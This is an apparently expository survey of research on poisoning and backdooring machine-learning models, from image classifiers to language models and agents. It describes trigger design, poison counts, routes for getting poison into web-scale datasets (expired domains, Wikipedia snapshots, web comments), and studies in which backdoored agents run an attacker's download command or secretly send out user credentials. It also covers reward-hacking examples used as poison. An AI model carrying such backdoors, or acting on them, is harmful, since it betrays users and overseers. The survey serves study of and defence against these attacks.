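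The researchers repeated the poisoning experiment on photographs of six famous people. The classifiers had to distinguish the person with the most photographs from the other five, with 300 images each for training, validation and testing. For seven of the eight targets that also served as surrogates, the most damaging surrogate at 20% poison had the same level of complexity as the target, so the rule held better than on the digits. Random forests resisted less well, with error rising from 21–22% without poison to 31% under the worst surrogate attack. The error of the smaller neural networks doubled, from 16–17% to 33–34%.

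### How an attacker with less knowledge did more damage

Against the simple linear SVM in the digit experiment, the perfect-knowledge attack reached an error of 9%, while an attacker with a simple logistic surrogate reached 26%. This does not contradict the inequality, which favors the better informed attacker but describes only a single small move over which the loss is nearly linear. In the experiment, each poisoned image typically moved through about a hundred steps, the loss curved along the way, and the search could stop at a local maximum.

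Suppose the target's validation loss is 1.0 where the search starts. In one direction it rises to 1.2 after one unit, dips to 1.1, and then climbs to 2.0 at five units. An attacker who follows the target's gradient stops at the first peak, where the loss is 1.2. If the surrogate's loss rises all the way, an attacker who follows its gradient continues to five units, where the target's loss is 2.0. Both attackers start in the same direction, so the surrogate gives no advantage on the first small step, as the inequality requires. The advantage comes later, because the surrogate's smoother loss has no peak at one unit where the attacker would stop.

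The better-informed attacker could have placed the poison at the same spot, but the gradient search did not find it. A designer who tested the simple SVM with only that search would have expected an error of at most 9%. A perfect-knowledge test should therefore include surrogate attacks.

Demontis and colleagues advise designers to prefer simpler models with stronger regularization. Under the perfect-knowledge attack, the simple SVM had an error of 9%, compared with 34% for the complex one. With poison made against the most damaging surrogate, the errors were 26% and 41%. Regularization still helped, but by much less than the perfect-knowledge attack suggested.

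The surrogate attacker's poison may have been easier to notice. Digits poisoned against simple classifiers showed large changes that a person could see, whereas those poisoned against complex classifiers looked almost like the originals. The experiment let the attacker set the labels. If people had labelled or checked the images, they might have caught some of the more damaging ones.

### Limits of the 2019 results

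The training sets were small, with 500 digits or 300 faces, and the classifiers distinguished only two classes. Many of the largest effects also required a lot of poison. At 5% poison, the error of the simple linear SVM stayed at or below 7% whichever surrogate was used. The surrogates for poisoning were all linear classifiers or SVMs, so the experiments did not test whether poison made against one neural network works on another.

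That gap had a technical cause. Demontis and colleagues described efficient availability poisoning of neural networks as an open problem, two years after the back-gradient method had made the calculation possible in principle. Training a network has no single best solution for the attacker to predict, and the attacker has to simulate the training repeatedly. Integrity poisoning has a more modest goal, changing the model's output for only a few inputs, and StingRay had already shown that it worked on networks.

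### Transfer since 2019

The calculation has since become practical on a much larger scale. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) developed an efficient way to compute gradients through the whole training of a large model, the same basic idea as in the 2017 study. They used it to poison training data and outperformed earlier attacks on accuracy by a factor of about ten. The computation needed for the gradient therefore no longer prevents availability poisoning of large models. The attacker still needs a training process to compute the gradient from, either the target's or a surrogate's.

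Newer integrity attacks have transferred well between neural networks. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) tests a backdoor attack in which the attacker uses a surrogate model to plan the poison for a classifier of small photographs. When the surrogate's architecture and training method both differed from the target's, attack success rates were within 3.28 percentage points of those with a matching surrogate, and the difference was at most one point in 18 of 25 configurations. A different architecture also made little difference in the FAIL result for images. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poison that works regardless of which model produced it or trains on it.

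A surrogate can also match or beat the target's own model as a source of poison for language models. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) compares ways of choosing poisoned examples that produce a strong backdoor. One of them uses TRAK, a method that estimates how much each training example influences a model. The researchers used TRAK to choose a set of examples on each of ten models, then tried every set on every model. The set chosen on the target's own model was never the most effective. Even if all ten sources were equally good, the target's own model would come first only about one time in ten, but the result still suggests that access to the target gave this method little or no advantage.

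## 2017 to 2023: Backdoors planted without access to the model

An attacker can usually plant a backdoor without computing anything on the target model or a surrogate, whereas poisoning that raises a model's errors in general usually requires such a calculation. The attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with the desired behaviour, and the model learns the connection during the victim's ordinary training. The attacker does not have to compute gradients, because the learning algorithm computes them for every training example, including the poisoned ones.

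### Why clean data do not undo a backdoor

In the example spam filter, an email containing only "prize" scores 1 and goes to the spam folder. Suppose a spammer picks a word that is rare in email, such as "marzipan", and sends harmless messages that contain it. The recipients leave these in the inbox, so the filter trains on them as legitimate mail, and each one lowers the weight of "marzipan" a little. Ordinary emails do not contain the word, so its feature is 0 and they do not change its weight. If the weight falls to −2, a later email with "prize" and "marzipan" scores −1 and reaches the inbox. An email with only "prize" still scores about 1, and the filter's accuracy on test data hardly changes.

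In availability poisoning, the clean training data counteracts the poison. To make the filter block genuine invoices, an attacker must raise the weight of "invoice", but every genuine invoice in the training data lowers it. The amount and kind of poison needed depend on the rest of the training data and on the learner, so attacks like the one from 2012 refit a model to compare candidate points. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes partly avoided this problem by working mainly through rare words.

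A neural network has no separate weight for each trigger, but training on clean data does little to remove the link between a trigger and the attacker's chosen label, because clean data seldom contain the trigger. The attacker needs to know what kind of input the model takes and which triggers are rare in ordinary data. The attacker must also be able to get examples with suitable labels into the training set, which is a capability rather than knowledge.

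### Two attackers in 2017

Two studies from 2017 planted backdoors in image classifiers in much the same way but assumed very different attackers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a user who pays somebody else to train a neural network, or who downloads a pretrained one and adapts it. In both cases, the attacker is the one who trains the original network. The user specifies the architecture and accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on validation data that the attacker has not seen. Within those limits, the attacker can add training data, change the settings of the learning algorithm or set the parameters by hand. Gu and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work on poisoning had assumed a weaker attacker, but justified the change on the grounds that many users outsource training because deep networks are expensive to train.

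In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only add a few samples to someone else's training data. They considered these the weakest assumptions in the poisoning literature.

| | Gu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Trains the model | Adds samples to the training data |
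| Architecture | Known | Unknown |
| Training data | Known | Unknown, apart from the attacker's own samples |
| Trained parameters | Known, and the attacker can change them | Unknown |
| Labels of the poison | The attacker chooses them | The attacker chooses them |

Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. On handwritten digits, the trigger was one or more bright pixels in a corner that is otherwise always dark. The backdoored network gave the attacker's label to over 99% of images with the trigger. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an ordinary network. In a classifier of US traffic signs, a sticker about the size of a Post-it note made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs. When the researchers photographed a real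 stop sign with a Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Most of this could be done without control over training, although in some of the digit runs the researchers had to change the training settings before the network learned the poisoned examples. Control over the model was more useful when the user later retrained it. After a user adapted the traffic sign network to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor in a way that an attacker who only contributes data cannot. They found the units in the original network that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20, which lowered the adapted network's accuracy to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger.

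### Five to a few hundred poisoned faces

Chen and colleagues tested their weaker attacker on face recognition, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people taken from YouTube videos. The attacker wants the network to mistake other people for one chosen person, the target, and labels every poisoned image with the target's name. The attack success rate is the percentage of images with the trigger that the network identifies as the target. The table shows results for a network trained from scratch.

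| Trigger | Poison count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person's photograph, with slight random noise | 5 | 100% in each of ten runs |
| Medium-sized glasses pasted onto faces | 57 | About 90% |
| Random pattern blended into the whole image | 115 | 97% |
| Cartoon blended into the whole image | 115 | 83% |
| Large black-framed glasses, faint in the poison but solid in use | 57 | 7% |

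In these tests, the poisoned networks identified clean images about as accurately as an unpoisoned network, which was right 97.8% of the time. In the two attacks the researchers checked, removing the 5% of training images farthest from the average image removed none of the poison.

The last row shows that the choice of trigger greatly affects the success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network learns black-framed glasses less easily than sunglasses because they change less of the face. But adding more poisoned images made up for a poor trigger. With 577 poisoned images, every pair of faint glasses they tried had a success rate above 90%.

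The best trigger also depended on the model. The researchers repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, a network already trained on other photographs of faces, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The cartoon now needed 1,154 images to reach 93%, while the random pattern needed only 11 to reach almost 100%. An attacker who cannot inspect the target would not know this in advance, so knowledge of the model could still help an attacker decide which trigger to use and how few poisoned images would be enough.

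In another test, five people wore real glasses and the researchers photographed each from five angles. The poison for each person's test combined photographs of the other four with digitally edited images. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for two of the five people to pass as the target in every photograph, but even 200 were not enough for the other three.

The conditions were easier than the description of the attacker suggests. The poisoned images in the main tests came from a separate part of the same dataset, so the attacker did not know the training images but had similar ones. The poisoning rate was also far higher among images with the target's label than across the whole dataset. The dataset had about 470 images per person on average, so 57 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the total, would make up roughly a tenth of the images with that label.

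The attacker also has to control labels. Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider or intruder in the team that collects and labels the data. Such a person could probably see some of the training images too. Controlling labels is easier in language model pretraining, because anyone who writes a web page decides what text follows the trigger.

### Poisoned instructions

Attackers can also plant backdoors in language models through instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of many tasks, each stated as an instruction. Developers often build instruction-tuning datasets from outside contributions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who contributes between 20 and several hundred examples and has no access to the victim's weights. In their main test, the attacker tries to make the model classify any text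 that mentions "James Bond" as positive, even in tasks the attacker did not poison.

The simplest poison would be any text with the trigger phrase and the label "positive". Wan and colleagues asked which texts would work best, and began with a linear classifier that counts words and phrases. One training step on a text labelled positive raises the weight of the trigger phrase in proportion to

x_T / (1 + e^(g(x)))

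Here x_T is the number of times the trigger phrase occurs in the text, and g(x) is the classifier's current score, which is high for positive texts. A text that contains the phrase twice and scores −2 has a value of 1.76. One that contains it once and scores 2 has a value of 0.12, so it moves the weight only about a fifteenth as far. The best poison contains the phrase many times and has a low score despite its positive label.

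The attacker cannot see the victim's scores, so Wan and colleagues used predictions from a surrogate language model they had trained. They ranked candidate texts by the number of times the trigger appeared minus the surrogate's estimated probability that the text was positive, with both scaled from 0 to 1. The method computes no gradients, but it does use knowledge of the training data, because the candidates came from the same datasets that the attacker would poison, with people's names replaced by the trigger. Those datasets are public, so it is reasonable to assume the attacker knows them. Wan and colleagues call the attack black-box, but it is closer to grey-box on Biggio and Roli's scale.

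After training on data that included 100 poisoned examples with false labels, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger as positive, averaged over 13 tasks it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. When the attacker could use only correctly labelled texts, which a human checker would accept, the figure was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. The attack even worked with "this talentless actor" as the trigger, although the model had learned in pretraining that the phrase is an insult.

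The surrogate helped, but the attack did not depend on it. When Wan and colleagues chose 100 falsely labelled examples at random, the model misclassified 83.8% of texts in sentiment tasks, compared with 69.2% for examples selected with the surrogate. In toxic-language tasks, random examples did much worse than selected ones, at 37.7% compared with 70.7%. Selection therefore made the backdoor spread to more kinds of task, but an attacker interested only in sentiment would have done better without it.

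The result depends on a high poisoning rate. The model trained on ten datasets with about 500 examples each, so 100 poisoned examples were about 2% of the data. It went through this data ten times. After two passes, the attack's success rate was 21.4%, because the model learned the backdoor more slowly than the ordinary tasks. Stopping there as a defence would have left accuracy 4.5 percentage points lower. Another defence removed the 6.3% of examples on which the model had the highest loss, which included half of the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest lowered the success rate to 35.2% and reduced accuracy by 3 percentage points.

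Wan and colleagues warned that larger models were easier to poison, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this finding as a concern because models are getting larger. The finding held in the test with "James Bond", where the model with 3 billion parameters had more than twice the error of the one with 770 million. But in a second test, where the trigger was meant to spoil the model's answers in any task, it lowered the smallest model's scores by 36.9 points on average and those of the largest, with 11 billion parameters, by 25. The study is therefore weak evidence that larger models are generally easier to poison.

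### Getting poison into web-scale datasets

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed two ways that an outsider with little money could do the same to datasets that people actually use. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys an expired web domain that a dataset still lists, and so controls the images that users later download from that domain. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page on a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, which preserves the edit even if moderators soon undo it.

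The first route exists because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions or names, and each user downloads the images separately. The researchers examined ten such datasets in 2022. The table gives the share of images on expired domains and the share an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. The last column concerns hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file and used to check whether it has changed.

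| Dataset | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | Added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | Added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | Only a kind that attackers can fool |
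| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | None |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | Already present, but rarely checked |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Already present, but rarely checked |

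An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) for $60 a year, or the same share of COYO-700M for the same price. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, only 0.00025% of the dataset, and leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. This was integrity poisoning without a trigger, so it does not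 show how well a backdoor would have worked.

The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They worked from the published history of edits and snapshots, and made no edits themselves. The estimates leave out the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who made so many malicious edits, so an attacker would probably have reached far fewer articles.

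These attackers know public facts that the 2012 attacker had no need to consider, such as which addresses a dataset lists or when a site takes its snapshots. They know nothing about the models that people will train on the data, and some of those models may not have been designed yet. Keeping a model's architecture and parameters secret therefore doesn't make this kind of poisoning any harder.

Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers before publishing. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets then added hashes, and the researchers gave img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded, an option to check them. The check protects anyone who uses it against split-view poisoning, but it also discards images that changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million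 were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of which had presumably changed for harmless reasons. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the study first appeared, had no hashes.

The researchers proposed that Wikipedia snapshot its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while moderators correct it. They had no similar remedy for Common Crawl, because nobody has a trusted copy of the whole web to compare it with.

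### The web as a route since 2023

The prices and percentages from 2022 and 2023 are out of date, but the general conclusion has held up. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes poisoning web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

Wikipedia has become a smaller part of the problem. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for pretraining. Altering 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about 0.004% of the dataset. But 6.5% of English Wikipedia is still hundreds of thousands of articles. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that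 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who knows even less than the one of 2023. This attacker has no access to the model, its code or its data and does not know which pages a crawler will visit, but can post comments on public websites and run published filtering programs. The researchers estimated the chance that a comment would end up in a training set by inserting text into pages that Common Crawl had already collected. They found comments on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

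0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore succeed on about 0.13% of them, and would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments. As in the face recognition experiments, an attacker who knows less has to supply more data. Text in automatically placed advertisements did not reach the training data, because crawlers do not capture it. Text that does reach the training data may not have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text favouring one company over another, and found that fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the bias, and more of it in larger models.

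In 2023, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had used expired domains to poison Conceptual Captions 3M or LAION-400M, and found none. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported evidence of deliberate poisoning by other means. They traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Two trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and the third, Poison Fountain, feeds them text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl contained 564 documents from these tools, and one of the generated pages had reached FineWeb, a public dataset for pretraining. In a separate test, two thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples had defects, but 93.6% passed a public set of filters, compared with 95.0% of real code.

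These tools waste a crawler's time or aim to make models worse in general, and none of them plants a backdoor. The second aim is availability poisoning, which has to compete with everything a model learns from clean data. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that people with no access to a model or its developer can get deliberately faulty material into the web data on which developers train, but they did not show that this had harmed any model.

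## 2024 to 2026: Backdoor experiments in language model training

An attacker who posts text on the web cannot know how much other text a developer will train on. Training on more data gives the developer some protection if a backdoor requires poisoning a certain share of the data (the poisoning rate), because the attacker has to write more to keep up, but none if it requires a certain number of poisoned documents (the poison count). The first pretraining experiments measured poison as a share of the data. Later ones found that the count mattered more for simple backdoors, but the evidence for complicated ones is less clear.

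### Poison as a share of the data

Most earlier experiments on language models poisoned the fine-tuning data, because pretraining a new model for every test is expensive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then post-trained them as chatbots on clean data. Their attacker can add documents with any content to the pretraining data. These documents make up at most 0.1% of the tokens in most tests. The attacker does not know the model's architecture and has no influence on post-training or the order of the training data.

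The researchers tested four behaviours separately. In three of them, a trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat the text of its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth was a general preference, with no trigger, for one product over another or for a false statement over a true one.

An attack counted as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after post-training, and three of the four attacks did. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. The trigger made up to 100% of a poisoned model's answers gibberish, and without it the model wrote no more gibberish than an unpoisoned one. The attack on safety training failed because the poisoned models did not consistently give more harmful answers than unpoisoned ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

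The study showed that poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens was enough for three attacks, but it did not show that any of them needed that much. For the gibberish backdoor, 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and even 0.001% had a clear effect after post-training. The researchers also could not tell whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens.

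The difference matters for large training sets because, at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have to supply a billion tokens for every trillion. Zhang and colleagues considered this feasible because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they used, so an attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would control nearly 0.3% of the data. Wikipedia makes up far less of the newer Dolma 3, so the same edits would control a much smaller share of it.

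### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. Their attacker can change a fixed number of training examples in any way and wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, which made eight combinations of model size and data quantity. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

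The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 100 would have a perplexity of 100. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack did not succeed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

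Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with each model's usual training data. The last column gives how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of that data.

| Parameters | Usual training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
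| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The poisoning rate fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well. Extra runs with the smaller models also gave similar results when the amount of clean data varied fourfold and the model's size stayed the same.

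The results also fit those of the 2024 study, in which a million poisoned tokens clearly worked and 100,000 did not clearly work. Souly and colleagues' attacks failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The comparison is rough because the documents differed and the earlier study measured success after post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 study, argues that experiments that set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data are unrealistic because they involve amounts that would probably never exist.

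Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed the pretraining of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack required more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples processed before each update. The researchers suggest that this is because the model needs a certain number of updates that include poisoned examples.

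### Fine-tuning and further clean training

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

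These tests, however, varied only one kind of clean data. Every dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Those refusals are the most direct evidence in the training data that the model's response should depend on the trigger, and the experiment did not test what happens without them.

Training on clean data after the poisoned data can weaken a backdoor. The researchers took three versions of the model with the language-switching backdoor, all with success rates near 100%, and trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rates fell slowly, at speeds that depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier training. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three versions, the researchers did not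 try to explain the differences. In their main experiment, poison appeared throughout training, so the final measurement did not follow a long period of clean data. An attacker who poisons web pages cannot choose when a developer's training run will reach them.

The study is also limited because Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training and tested only simple behaviours. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers stressed that writing gibberish is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. They left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned data.

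### Backdoors that make an agent act

An agent is a system in which a language model's output can take effect directly, for instance as commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent run a harmful command. They assumed an attacker who can add documents making up at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and who does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the data or anything about post-training.

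The researchers trained models with Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture from scratch in three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages: training on example conversations, training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for solving command-line tasks. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

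One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. A user at that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not need to supply the trigger.

In the main results, a test prompt counts as a success if the harmful command appears in at least one of 32 answers to it. The table gives the success rates per prompt and per answer, measured after all post-training and averaged over three training runs.

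| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 answers | Success per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Suppose each answer contains the command with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in 32 answers is then

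1 − (1 − p)³²

If p is 10%, this comes to about 97%, so a backdoor that usually fails can look almost certain to work. Actual success rates varied between prompts. For the rare string at 4 billion parameters, a p of 1.8% on every prompt would give about 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a few prompts.

Hu and colleagues justify their measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker does not care which user is affected. For a single request, the relevant figure for the largest model is 50.9%, which is also better for comparison with success rates in other studies.

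The researchers checked whether the answers contained the command and did not count actual break-ins. In a sample of the commands, a language model judged that 98.5% of those triggered by the file path would have worked as written.

Post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor much more visible. For the largest model and the file path trigger, success over 32 answers rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after training on example conversations. The pretrained model did not yet know the format in which an agent receives requests. The two later stages hardly changed the result. On prompts without a trigger, the post-trained models produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers, and they scored about the same as unpoisoned models on ordinary benchmarks.

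The form of the poison also mattered. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% result, while documents that imitated conversations with an agent, much like those in the 2024 study, led to only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily replaces a pattern of response but does not correct something the model has learned as a fact. An evaluator who tried only the imitated conversations would have concluded that the attack hardly works.

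### Is the count constant for complicated behaviour?

In the agent experiment, attack success rose with model size, although all three sizes trained on the same clean data and the same roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. If success depended only on the number of poisoned documents, the three sizes should have done equally well. The result is consistent with the weaker claim that larger models need no more poison than smaller ones. Souly and colleagues had increased model size and clean data together. They suggest that larger models learn more from each poisoned example, which could make up for any weakening by the extra clean data. Hu and colleagues kept the data the same, so nothing in their experiment offset the advantage of size.

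The finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough did not hold for this behaviour. Hu and colleagues ran five tests with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, and the harmful command never appeared. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model answered each prompt 32 times. It produced the command at least once for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of all answers.

The same group also tested 50,000 documents with the rare string on models that had trained on different amounts of data:

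| Parameters | Training data (tokens) | Poisoning rate | At least one success in 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The number of poisoned examples was the same in all three cases, but the results differed greatly, and neither the poisoning rate nor model size explains their order. Each figure comes from a single training run. In the main experiment, changing only the random seed produced results from 0.3% to 9.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so these runs are not enough to determine whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more.

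Fine-tuning experiments give clearer evidence. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes an agent secretly send out the user's credentials. The attacker publishes the model and so controls all of the fine-tuning, which gives them much more power than someone who posts text on the web. But the researchers varied the poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked for at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

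No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, although 750 could be as much as 49% of the data. Backdoors commonly succeeded from about 1,000 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. Near this threshold, results depended heavily on the random seed, and four runs with the same amounts of poisoned and clean data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, so these results give narrower support to the claim that a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data.

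Larger models are not always more vulnerable. In the test of company preferences by Graf and colleagues, clean fine-tuning removed more of the bias from larger models. Before fine-tuning, poison at a rate of 0.1% had raised the share of comparisons with the attacker's desired outcome by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). Afterwards, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 points in the largest. The largest had trained on about 20 times as much poison, because the researchers gave larger models more data. The result may differ from that of the agent study because a preference has no trigger. It affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning can change directly, whereas clean fine-tuning data hardly ever contain a rare trigger.

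### When clean data strengthen the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where poisoned examples had little effect on their own but planted a backdoor when mixed with clean examples. The researchers in the studies described above had all expected clean data either to weaken a backdoor or to leave it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues built both the poisoned and the clean fine-tuning data and varied the mixture, without modeling a particular attacker.

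One experiment used examples of reward hacking as the poison, in which a model satisfies the letter of a grading rule instead of doing the task well. Every poisoned example began with an instruction that explicitly asked for this behaviour, and this instruction served as the trigger. Developers sometimes add such instructions in the hope that the model will then misbehave only when told to. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples at a time, then asked it general questions and had another language model judge whether the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people.

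Before fine-tuning, 4.3% of the answers under the trigger instruction were misaligned. The rate was 6.7% after training on 970 poisoned examples, but 15.7% when only 194 of the 970 examples (20%) were poisoned. Under the ordinary instruction, it stayed at 4.5%. The effect was moderate, and these figures may overstate the rate at the end of training because they average the highest rates from three runs.

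A second experiment had a much larger effect. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier work had shown that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. A copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Without the lists for other users, even 20 times as many of the Michael lists led to German answers at most 4% of the time.

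Clarke and colleagues propose that a language model trained only on poisoned examples may connect the behaviour with the kind of task instead of the trigger. It then behaves normally in conversation, where that task does not come up. Suppose, similarly, that every poisoned email in the example spam filter's training data is a newsletter that contains "marzipan" and has the label "legitimate". The filter could link the label to either "newsletter" or "marzipan". If it also trains on newsletters without "marzipan" that people have marked as spam, only "marzipan" can explain the difference in labels.

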